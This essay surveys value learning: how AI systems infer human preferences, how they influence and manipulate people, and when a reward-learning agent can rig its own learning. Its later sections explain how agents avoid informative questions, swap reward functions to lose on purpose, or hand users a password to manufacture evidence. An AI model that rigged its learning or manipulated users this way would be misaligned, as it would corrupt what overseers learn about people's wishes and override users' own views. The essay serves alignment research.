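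### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. When people with higher social security numbers bid more, nearly everyone regards this as a bias rather than a sincere wish to pay more when one's number is high. The behaviour fits both explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. *Normative assumptions* defines such an assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy.

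Its main example is that regret, in the everyday sense, reveals what a person wanted. Suppose that someone is given either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says that he is happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. His remarks are behaviour too, so they are compatible with his wanting the phone and enjoying saying the opposite. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, then he prefers the sword. He still might not be rational, since he could want the sword, intend to lie about it and be very bad at lying. But if he also keeps trying to get the sword in many versions of the experiment, this explanation has to make him bad at lying and competent at getting what he wants, which is more complicated than assuming he is rational throughout. Occam's razor, which was useless before, therefore begins to help once the learner assumes that expressions of regret are truthful.

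The assumption is only roughly right. A person thanking a beloved relative for a present may hide their regret, and a commenter pointed out that someone could tend to regret every choice. A system that relied on regret alone might try to minimise it, perhaps by keeping people from finding out what they had missed.

Another commenter, on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, suggested assuming that people get better at obtaining what they want. For example, a toddler offered a cricket and a cupcake eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth trial reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. This assumption is much weaker than full rationality, but it also seems to imply that a heroin user who returns to the drug more and more reliably has discovered a preference for it. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* similarly says that an AI system could infer that people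 really want heroin and are mistaken in not trying it.

Armstrong's question about whether drunken behaviour reveals true values has the same structure. If a man insults his host after several drinks, the alcohol may have impaired his planner, or it may have removed the inhibitions that hid his real opinion. The insult is the same either way, so a judgement about how much the drunken self should count is also a normative assumption.

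According to *Normative assumptions*, assumptions such as "regret reveals what a person wants" are neither correct nor incorrect, and we should ask only whether they give a good definition of what people want. A commenter noted that this seems to presuppose moral anti-realism. It at least presupposes that there is no further fact about what the person wants. If there is such a fact, the assumption about regret is true or false, even though no observation could show which. Either way, designers have to choose their assumptions on grounds other than observation.

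### What current methods assume

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, so for two dishes

log[P(cake) / P(fruit)] = β[R(cake) − R(fruit)],

where β measures how reliably the person follows their preferences. Suppose that someone takes cake 80% of the time. The left-hand side is then about 1.39. If β is 1, they prefer cake by 1.39 units, and if β is 2, by about 0.69, which is only a change of scale. If β is −1, they prefer fruit by 1.39 units and generally choose against their own preferences. Assuming that β is positive rules out this last reading, and the frequencies then fix how much more the person wants one dish than the other, up to scale.

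Inferring preferences from choices works well if people's errors are random. But if a cafeteria always puts the cake in front and a customer named Joe always takes it, the model will infer that Joe wants cake, even if he takes it only because it is in front. More days of data will make the model more confident. The reward models used to train chatbots usually rely on a similar formula, so they can make the same kind of mistake when people's judgments of answers are systematically biased.

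One response is to learn the biases too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2020 interview with the podcast AXRP that he tried to do this with deep learning because existing methods assumed that people were optimal and listing all their biases by hand looked hard. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising method of this kind, in which a flexible model of the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. The starting point is a normative assumption, since a planner that started out anti-rational could adapt to the same behaviour. When Shah republished Armstrong's informal account of the theorem, before the interview, he asked whether a machine could learn biases and rewards together and summarised the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

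The difficulty also appears in the recent kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, but their choices alone did not show whether tiredness had made their planners worse or their reward functions had changed.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the framework itself, including the assumptions that people approximately maximise expected utility and that a reward function can represent their preferences. It proposes alternatives that allow for people's limited ability to reason and for values that have no common measure. Better models of how people think could exclude many bad explanations. But if two of a person's values really have no common measure, an accurate model will leave them unranked, and a system that has to trade one against the other will still need a ranking from another source.

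### Keeping several readings open

A learner could keep a probability distribution over many reward functions, rather than commit to one, and act to do well on average. This is sensible when more evidence is coming, since an uncertain system has a reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. But evidence never changes the relative odds of two interpretations of a person that predict the same behaviour. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, the designer's initial assumptions set those odds permanently.

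Averaging also makes the scale of the scores matter, though that ambiguity had seemed harmless. A system might give a 60% probability to Joe's wanting fruit (fruit 1, cake 0) and 40% to his wanting cake (cake 1, fruit 0). Fruit then scores 0.6 on average and cake 0.4, so the system serves fruit. Doubling the numbers in the second reading leaves Joe's ranking under that reading unchanged but raises cake's average to 0.8, so the system serves cake. Joe's choices don't determine the right scale, so the designer has to set it. And if no fact settles what Joe wants, the 60% is a weight in a compromise rather than a probability, as in Armstrong's later procedure for combining a person's conflicting preferences.

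A more cautious system could keep a set of readings and act only when the same action is best under all of them. Designers would first have to exclude the anti-rational readings, because the same action is best under both R and −R only when the choice makes no difference. The system could then safely act where the remaining readings agreed, without choosing between them. Where they disagreed, it would have to wait or ask, which postpones the choice until it acts, and if waiting has consequences, then waiting is also a choice between the readings.

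### Learning less, or asking

Another reply is that an AI system doesn't need a theory of everything a person cares about. *What is narrow value learning?* contrasts the ambitious project of defining the best possible behaviour with the narrower one of learning to produce the behaviour people want in some domain. A system that schedules deliveries to Joe's cafeteria doesn't need to know how he weighs pleasure against health.

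This narrow approach avoids having to settle many of the preferences that the evidence leaves open, though fewer than it first appears. If the same system also arranges the counter, it has to put one dish in front, which will affect what Joe eats. The approach works best on familiar tasks, where people already agree on what counts as doing the job well. In a new situation, a system may have to compare resources whose value depends on what people will eventually use them for, so it needs at least a rough idea of those people's wider aims.

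Shah goes further and doubts that designers need a theory of human values before building helpful systems. He and his friends are confused about human values, he observes, yet his friends are more or less aligned with him, and superhumanly intelligent versions of them sound broadly fine to him. An AI system could behave like a well-motivated personal assistant. Faced with an unfamiliar choice, it would explain the options and their consequences and ask which the person preferred. If it foresaw that the answer would depend on the order of its questions, it would ask how the person wanted to be asked. If that failed too, Shah suggests picking at random or taking an average.

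Armstrong doubts that a system can ask good questions without already knowing a lot about what people value. A robot that asks whether it may move six centimetres to the right is usually wasting its owner's time, but the question matters a lot if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. The robot must also infer a preference from the answer, which raises the planner problem again. Shah agrees that a safe system will need some knowledge of human values, and notes that language models already contain plenty of it, but he denies that the system needs to know nearly all human values.

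Shah seems to be right on this narrower point, because the theorem does not require anyone to write the normative assumptions down. A system could learn them from what people write about one another's motives and mistakes, if its designers were willing to treat those writings as a guide. The comparison with friends is less reassuring, because friends have limited power to act on a slight misunderstanding, and a far more capable system would not be so limited.

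Shah's assistant puts off deciding what the person prefers for as long as it can. When it picks at random or takes an average, it makes the decision itself, though without favouring any particular answer. More often, the person will decide by answering a question from the assistant. That seems much better than having a machine decide for them, but the assistant will have chosen what to explain and how to word the question, and the person may have had no preference until it asked.

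## From interpreting a person to influencing and manipulating them

The third step of the argument is that resolving a person's preferences and acting on the result influences the person. Suppose a program infers from Joe's old cafeteria receipts that he wants fruit. An engineer then changes one of its normative assumptions, and it infers that he wants cake. This doesn't affect Joe, because only the program's interpretation of his preferences has changed. Any influence must come from acting on that interpretation, so that is the part of the step that needs examining.

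Interpreting a person and influencing them are easy to confuse because we can describe both as settling what someone wants. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that when a person fills in an underspecified value, the value really changes, provided that they could have filled it in differently. Her example is a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that the state must hold a monopoly on force to keep the peace, and the early aversion fits both. A program that predicts pacifism leaves the child as open to either view as before, but if it also chooses the child's books, it may steer the child towards one of them.

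In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political propositions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph expressing each view, based on the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the text until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. Even when the model had only a rating, and so no information about the person's reasons, people edited less than 30% of the paragraphs. Perhaps the model guessed their reasons well. Or perhaps many people had no particular reasons in mind and accepted any decent ones that led to roughly the right conclusion, in which case the model's interpretation became their stated opinion.

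### Questions, options and circumstances

A system that is unsure what someone wants will often ask. Kanwal and Tran write that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in how it forms. The system records the answer as evidence of an existing preference, and the person may see it that way too. Later answers may then agree with the first, as they did for the students whose prices followed their social security numbers, so the system's records won't show whether its question uncovered the preference or created it.

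Showing people options can affect what they want, even if nobody asks about their preferences. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated autocomplete assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, though it suggests how someone can approve every step and still reach a result they would not have reached alone. Choosing an option can then strengthen a weak preference for it. If a recommender wrongly guesses that an undecided listener likes jazz and so offers mostly jazz, the listener may pick some and come to like it, which makes the guess true.

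A system can also change what people want by changing their circumstances. Suppose an assistant with authority over someone's job applications reads her mixed feelings as a preference for salary over location, and accepts a job in another city. Two years later she has new friends and a mortgage and wants to stay, though the assistant never tried to persuade her of anything. Kanwal and Tran review research in which scarcity pushed people towards immediate relief and past investment made them persist with failing plans. Ammann draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on "transformative experiences", such as becoming a parent or living in an unfamiliar culture, which can change people's values in ways they cannot foresee.

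Rules about honest conversation would do nothing to prevent this last kind of influence. It also has the least direct evidence from AI systems, since experimenters can't easily move people to another city. The closest example in Kanwal and Tran's review is a study in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network and raised cooperation overall. The participants' behaviour changed, but their preferences may have stayed the same.

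### Influence compared with what

All these examples assume that the person would otherwise have come to prefer something else. Influence is a difference between what a person prefers after dealing with the system and what they would have preferred under some baseline:

influence = preference with the system − preference under the baseline.

Suppose a reader's support for nuclear power is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 60 after a year with a personalised news feed. With no feed, she would have listened to her family and reached 65, while a feed in date order would have taken her to 50. The personalised feed's influence is therefore +20 compared with her earlier self, −5 compared with no feed, and +10 compared with the date-ordered feed. Whether it made her more favourable to nuclear power depends on which baseline is used.

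*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that each baseline has its own problem. Using the person's earlier self as the baseline attributes every change to the system, but people also change without its influence, and many changes are good, such as becoming better informed by the news.

Comparing the person with how they would have developed without the system avoids this, but "without the system" is hard to define. For a recommender, it could mean random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all. How people would have developed alone is also not necessarily a good standard, since they might have become more polarised. Formal work often uses the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. That is precise, but an assistant that suddenly stops responding to someone who relies on it also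 affects that person.

The easiest baseline for measuring a system's influence is another system, because researchers can randomly assign people to one or the other. But this comparison measures only relative influence, so it will show no difference between two assistants that push everyone equally hard in the same direction.

The choice of baseline matters more when preferences are underdetermined. Someone with a settled preference would have kept it under most baselines, so the choice among them may make little difference. But if she has no settled preference, each alternative course of events might have led her to a different one.

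### Whether any arrangement is neutral

If every baseline itself influences people, a designer might conclude that there is nothing wrong with influence. *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, makes an argument of this kind about human planners. Their example is a cafeteria where the display affects what customers choose. The manager has to put the food in some order, and any order will lead customers to eat more of some things and less of others. If their choices depend on the order, there may be nothing they would choose "on their own" for the manager to match. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the manager may as well choose an order that leaves customers better off by their own judgment, while keeping every dish available.

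The same argument applies to AI, since a search engine has to put one result first and an assistant has to mention one consideration before another. Kanwal and Tran also say that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral". We therefore shouldn't demand that an AI system have no influence at all. But Thaler and Sunstein's advice about what to do instead relies on people's own judgement of what is better for them, which is a poor guide when that judgement depends on the arrangement. For example, customers who got used to fruit may be glad of it, but they might have been equally glad of cake if the arrangement had led them to it.

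The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that unavoidable effects on people's choices don't justify deliberately steering them. A manager who puts the fruit first because it arrived first affects what people eat. But a manager who studies people's weaknesses and places the fruit to exploit them takes some control over their choices, which then reflect the manager's tactics as well as their own view of the food. This seems right even when the manager means well.

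For AI, the reply suggests a rule about reasons. A system may order options by relevance, by price or at random, but the order should not depend on the preferences it would produce in the person. The rule would exclude some useful help, since people sometimes ask for help in changing what they want, and a tutor who couldn't try to make a subject interesting would be a bad tutor. It is also harder to apply to a trained system than to a manager, because training can select an arrangement for its effect on people without anyone deciding that it should. Carroll and colleagues suggest that even routine retraining and adjustment of a recommender could favour strategies that change users over the long term, if those strategies raise profits.

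### Experiments on changing people's minds

Several large experiments have recently tested how much AI systems can influence people in practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy, involving 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were compared with people who had chatted with a model about something neutral, so the baseline also involved AI.

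The models moved agreement by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and had time to research them, moved it by 8.3 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model.

Most of this had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. For this group, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment on giving, a model raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect of either on a new donation. One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect on opinions. It is unknown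 whether the effects of daily conversations would add up, and that matters more for an assistant people use every day.

These models were instructed to persuade, but writing assistants can also influence people who think they are only getting help with a sentence. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that people's attitudes on questions such as the death penalty moved towards the position built into an autocomplete tool. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.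 Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had already found a shift among 1,506 people writing about whether social media is good for society. In both studies the attitude survey followed the writing task, so neither result shows that the change lasted.

None of this yet shows that AI systems change preferences in the sense the argument needs. A person's support for a policy depends both on what they think it will do and on how much they care about those effects. Roughly,

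support = Σ (probability of each effect × value of that effect).

If a chatbot convinces someone that a rent cap would halve the number of new homes, she may turn against the cap while caring about housing as much as before. Her preferences over outcomes would change only if her values did. Hackenburg and colleagues' results look mostly like changed beliefs. Across their conditions, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), and the models' advantage disappeared when they had to write as briefly and slowly as debaters. This is only partly reassuring, because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and a long list of claims may persuade simply by making a case look strong.

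Moral judgements are closer to values, since a person's judgement of a case can change while the facts stay the same. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to change their ratings of some of the acts. It argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, for strictness if it was below, and in a random direction if it was at the midpoint. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and 6.8 at follow-up. The average for acts it had condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to this comparison.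 Ratings barely changed for acts that people had not discussed in moral terms.

These are the most direct results on changed values, but they need careful interpretation. The chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move there anyway, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their only evidence is that people found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing. Someone can like a persuader and still know what it is doing. A rating might also change because the person now imagines that the manager had no better candidate, which is a change in their beliefs about the case rather than in their values.

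*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma whether or not it gave a reason. Earlier work had found that this advice was close to arbitrary, favouring one side as readily as the other, so it influenced people without steering them towards a particular answer. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found the same with everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

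Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser from being convinced by its reasons, and their results suggest a good deal of deference. Someone who defers may have acquired only the belief that the machine is probably right, and may drop that belief as easily as they adopted it. Together, the experiments show that current systems can shift stated attitudes in either direction within minutes. There is much less evidence that they can give people lasting new values, and it comes from systems that researchers had instructed to try. A value learner would not have that instruction, so whether it would try to change people's values depends on what its objective rewards.

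### What makes influence manipulative

Much of this influence seems harmless, and some of it useful. To distinguish manipulation from other influence, Carroll and colleagues consider four elements that a definition might include.

An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent, in a deliberately minimal sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest of the four to define because people disagree about which changes are bad.

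None of the four is enough alone. A system may have an incentive that it never learned to act on, and a system still acting at random could do something manipulative by accident. If all intentional influence counted as manipulation, so would software that puts maths exercises in a helpful order, since its purpose is to change what students believe. True statements can also be manipulative, as when someone tells you about recent plane crashes to keep you from flying.

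Definitions of manipulation differ in what they require. Daniel Susser and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, define it as influencing a person's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. They don't require the person to end up worse off. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, writing about language models, leave out intent. They require that the person's response benefits the system, and they look for harm in the form of bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states or bad repercussions. They concede that this definition may wrongly include a story that plays on the emotions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, centres its definition on the system covertly steering the user towards an objective the user doesn't know about.

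Manipulation does not seem to require covertness, although Carroll and colleagues think it probably does. They argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. But suppose a companion chatbot tells its user how lonely it will be whenever he tries to log off. He sees what it is doing and resents it, but he stays. Carroll and colleagues define coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and he could leave at any time, so this isn't coercion. Most people would call it manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that is sometimes counterproductive.

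### A person with no view to override

All these definitions are easiest to apply when the manipulator overrode a preference the victim already had, but someone whose preferences are underdetermined may not have had one. Suppose Nadia has never thought about whether companies should be allowed to build chatbots that imitate the dead, and she asks her assistant to talk her through it. She will end up in favour if it begins with a widow who found comfort in such a chatbot, and against if it begins with a dead man whose imitation says things he would have hated. Both conversations contain the same true considerations in a different order. Either way, she will hold her view firmly and endorse it, even when she learns about the other conversation.

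We don't know how many people are like Nadia on any question. Teng and colleagues made some people more lenient about one act and stricter about another, but that doesn't show that a person would endorse either of two opposite views on the same act. Still, a case like Nadia's is possible, and it seems most likely on questions raised by new technology.

If the assistant tosses a coin to choose the opening story, it has influenced Nadia compared with the other conversation, but without an incentive or a plan. This isn't manipulation under any of the definitions, unless being unaware of the coin counts as harm in itself. Now suppose that a company selling these chatbots runs the assistant, which has learned to begin with the widow because users who hear about her first become customers. Nadia doesn't know this, and the conversation is word for word the same as one the coin toss could have produced.

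The definitions now disagree. This is manipulation under an account based on a hidden objective, and probably under Susser's too, if being swayed by the order of stories is a vulnerability. It is much less clear that it is manipulation under Kenton's, because Nadia deliberated, her beliefs are true and she doesn't regret the result. Carroll and colleagues discuss a further test, under which an action harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. Nadia later judges that she would not have been, but the version of her who might have judged otherwise never existed.

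The assistant had to begin somewhere, as does every teacher who introduces a new subject, and pupils who go on to endorse what they learned have no obvious complaint. But a good teacher doesn't choose where to begin according to which conclusion is more profitable. If the company had sold software for deleting the traces of the dead, the assistant would have begun with the dead man, and Nadia would now hold the opposite view just as sincerely. With the coin, her opinion is equally accidental, but nobody controls it. This is Hausman and Welch's objection to deliberate steering, and it applies even if she had no preference beforehand. If the company has wronged Nadia, it has violated her claim to form her own view without someone else choosing it for her.

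Her later endorsement is weak evidence that she has no complaint, because the same conversation produced it. She might well have objected if someone had asked her in advance whether a seller could choose the order. Her objection would reflect a preference about how she forms her views, which she can have even though she has no view about chatbots that imitate the dead.

The company's choice may also wrong people other than Nadia. Leading one undecided person one way makes little difference to public policy, but an assistant with millions of users could lead all of them the same way. A vote on the question could then come out as the company wished, with every voter sincerely endorsing the result. If the assistant instead tossed a separate coin for each user, about half would end up on each side and the public would still have to settle the question. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry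 that suppliers of persuasive AI could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

If the law ends up matching Nadia's view in both cases, an objective that measures only how well her preferences end up satisfied would score both conversations equally and would give no reason to prefer the coin to the company. A designer who objects to what the company did must therefore base that objection on something other than Nadia's preferences about the chatbots.

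## When a learner gains by steering what it learns

The company's assistant told Nadia about the widow first because users who heard that story first became customers. The fourth step of the argument is that a value learner can have a similar reason to steer people even when nobody is selling anything, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a learner can steer what it learns and what happens if it does.

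"Online" means that the system learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. Designers usually separate these stages, and a system that can no longer change its reward function gains nothing by steering what it learns. But an assistant that works with someone for years and keeps learning what they want is learning online.

### A score that depends on what the agent learns

Suppose an agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process, ρ, as a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ), once the history is complete. This definition covers genuine learning, but also a rule such as "adopt whatever reward function is on this piece of paper", even if the agent can write on the paper.

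The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected score,

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The history h determines both how well the agent does by each reward function, R(h), and how probable each reward function is, P(R | h, ρ). The agent can therefore raise its score either by doing well according to a given reward function or by making one that gives higher rewards more probable.

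The main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker's reward function, R_B, always gives 10, and the doctor's, R_D, always gives 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes the parents will say.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
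|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. Let μ be an environment, which here means a full account of what each parent would say if asked. Then there must be a fixed map η from environments to reward functions (or to probabilities over them) such that

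P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward function goes with that environment. When the parents agree, the obvious map assigns R_B to the world where both say banker and R_D to the world where both say doctor, and the agent can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if

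Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point partway through. A single answer can still change the agent's reward function completely, as long as no policy makes one change more likely than another policy does.

When the parents decide independently, the process passes this test, because either parent gives the child an even chance of each career. But no map η exists. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, η must assign R_B if the mother's answer is final and R_D if the father's is. The child's rule treats both answers as final, so η would have to assign both rewards to the same world.

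When the child knows in advance that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, asking the mother scores 10 and asking the father scores 1, so the child asks the mother. This is hardly learning, since the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

### Cake or death

The forerunner of this work is a thought experiment in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), adapted from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before acting. Suppose it foresees that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, and baking one will score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will remain evenly split, and causing three deaths will score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong compares this to people seeking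 plausible deniability. If cakes had been the easier option, the agent would have schemed to get someone to confirm that cake was right.

Armstrong's first remedy was a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct. The rule is based on how evidence works. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident of a claim should already be more confident of it. Likewise, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" should already value cake. If it does, it gains nothing by not asking. The rule is nearly the same condition as unriggability.

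He also found that the rule was too weak. Suppose the agent will learn before acting whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and a reliable informant is ready to tell it that the right option is the harder one. The situation is symmetrical, so hearing this leaves the expected probability of each view at one half, and the agent obeys the rule. Yet it does better by covering its ears. Without the message it produces three of whatever is easy and scores 1.5, and with the message it produces one of whatever is hard and scores 1. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule so that it holds given any fact f, including facts the agent does not know yet:

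E[P(u is correct | f, a)] = P(u is correct | f), for every set of values u and every action a.

He did not know how to build an agent that satisfied this, and suspected that it might be too strict to be useful.

### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot expect them to move in a particular direction, whatever it chooses to observe. If its reward function depends on the environment through a fixed map, the agent cannot expect that to move in a particular direction either.

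The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, if we may change the set of environments without changing the probability of any observation. The post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that takes over whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The child would hear each answer with the same probability as from two independent parents, but the career would now depend on one fact, the ghost's opinion.

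This mathematical equivalence doesn't make the original process a sensible way to choose a career. Without the ghost, the uninfluenceable counterpart needs odd reward functions. In the world where both parents would say banker, one version has the child maximise 1½R_B − ½R_D, which penalises success as a doctor, although neither parent suggested that.

The unriggable process can also become riggable when the child learns something true. If the child finds the mother's diary and concludes that she is 90% likely to say banker, asking her has an expected score of 9.1, while asking the father still has an expected score of 5.5. Finding the ghost's diary would not make the process riggable, because it would change what the child expected from both parents equally.

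An agent can exploit a learning process that is unriggable but influenceable, even without new information. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The chance of ending up with a reward for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But if it swaps, it gets its reward when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps, and the learning process produces the exact opposite of the intended goal.

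The average doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on which side the agent is playing. If the coin lands heads, the swap always changes the goal from a white win to a black win. Armstrong's stricter 2015 rule would have excluded the swap.

### What a riggable process can lead to

Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. If she will say banker and the father will say doctor, asking her scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking him scores 1, so the child still asks her. But asking the father scores one point higher under both R_B and R_D. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the agent's best policy is guaranteed to do worse than some other policy under every candidate reward function.

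They prove that this never happens with an unriggable process. With a riggable one, there is always some relabelling under which it happens. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others in a way that preserves mixtures of them, and keeps the rule for reaching each one. A small example shows why. If a process is riggable, there are two actions, a and b, that lead on average to different reward functions. Suppose the relabelled function that follows a gives 1 for a and 2 for b, and the one that follows b gives −1 for a and 0 for b. Both rank b above a. But an agent that takes a is scored by the first function and gets 1, while an agent that takes b is scored by the second and gets 0.

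A riggable process doesn't always give the agent something to gain from rigging it. Without the one-point penalty, the child would lose nothing by asking the mother, and if banking and medicine were equally rewarding, the child would have no reason to prefer either parent. But in such cases the incentive to rig is missing only because of the particular rewards and penalties, and a designer who doesn't know in advance which preferences will be easy to satisfy can't rely on those.

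An agent that rigs its learning still consistently maximises one ordinary reward function, which is the sum of the candidates weighted by their probabilities after each history. Armstrong and colleagues therefore criticise the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour. They also point out that nobody could tell from the combined reward function alone whether the process was riggable.

### The gridworld experiments

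Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a version of the career problem set on a 4 by 3 grid. The money is one square north of the agent's starting point and the stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. R_B gives 10 for reaching the money, R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it keeps an even mixture of R_B and R_D.

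For comparison, the researchers trained a "counterfactual" agent whose reward function is the one the mother would name, whether or not the agent visits her. They treated her answer as correct and judged both agents by it.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own reward function | Its score by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
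| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, either equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banker, the ordinary agent can predict her answer. But its reward function changes only when it reaches her, so it takes five steps to ask her and return to the money, which was one step away at the start. Going straight north would have been better under both R_B and R_D, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

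When both parents are certain to say doctor, the ordinary agent behaves like the one in the cake-or-death problem. As long as it avoids them, the money counts for half of 10, or 5, and it scores 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for one step. Under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have named, it scores −0.1 because the money is worth nothing.

The agent that visits the father does so because he is nearer. When he agrees with the mother, which is half the time, the agent scores 5.2 on average. When he disagrees, it walks to what she would call the wrong square and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

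These experiments illustrate the theorems, but they are not evidence of how often such behaviour would arise in practice, because the researchers built the faulty learning rules into the agents. Trial-and-error training then found the policies that scored best under those rules.

### Steering the evidence and steering the person

In the career examples, the agent chooses which evidence it receives but does not change the parents. The fourth step of the argument is that a learner gains by changing what people prefer, so it needs more support than these examples provide.

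*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a simple system that gains by changing people in a way that looks harmless. A bot runs an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to see its secret areas. It treats users as entitled if they know the password. If the bot can only ask for passwords and check them, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If it can also send users other messages, it earns more reward by giving them the password while nominally asking for it. The users then do know the password, so the bot's evidence is accurate, but it no longer shows what the designers wanted to find out.

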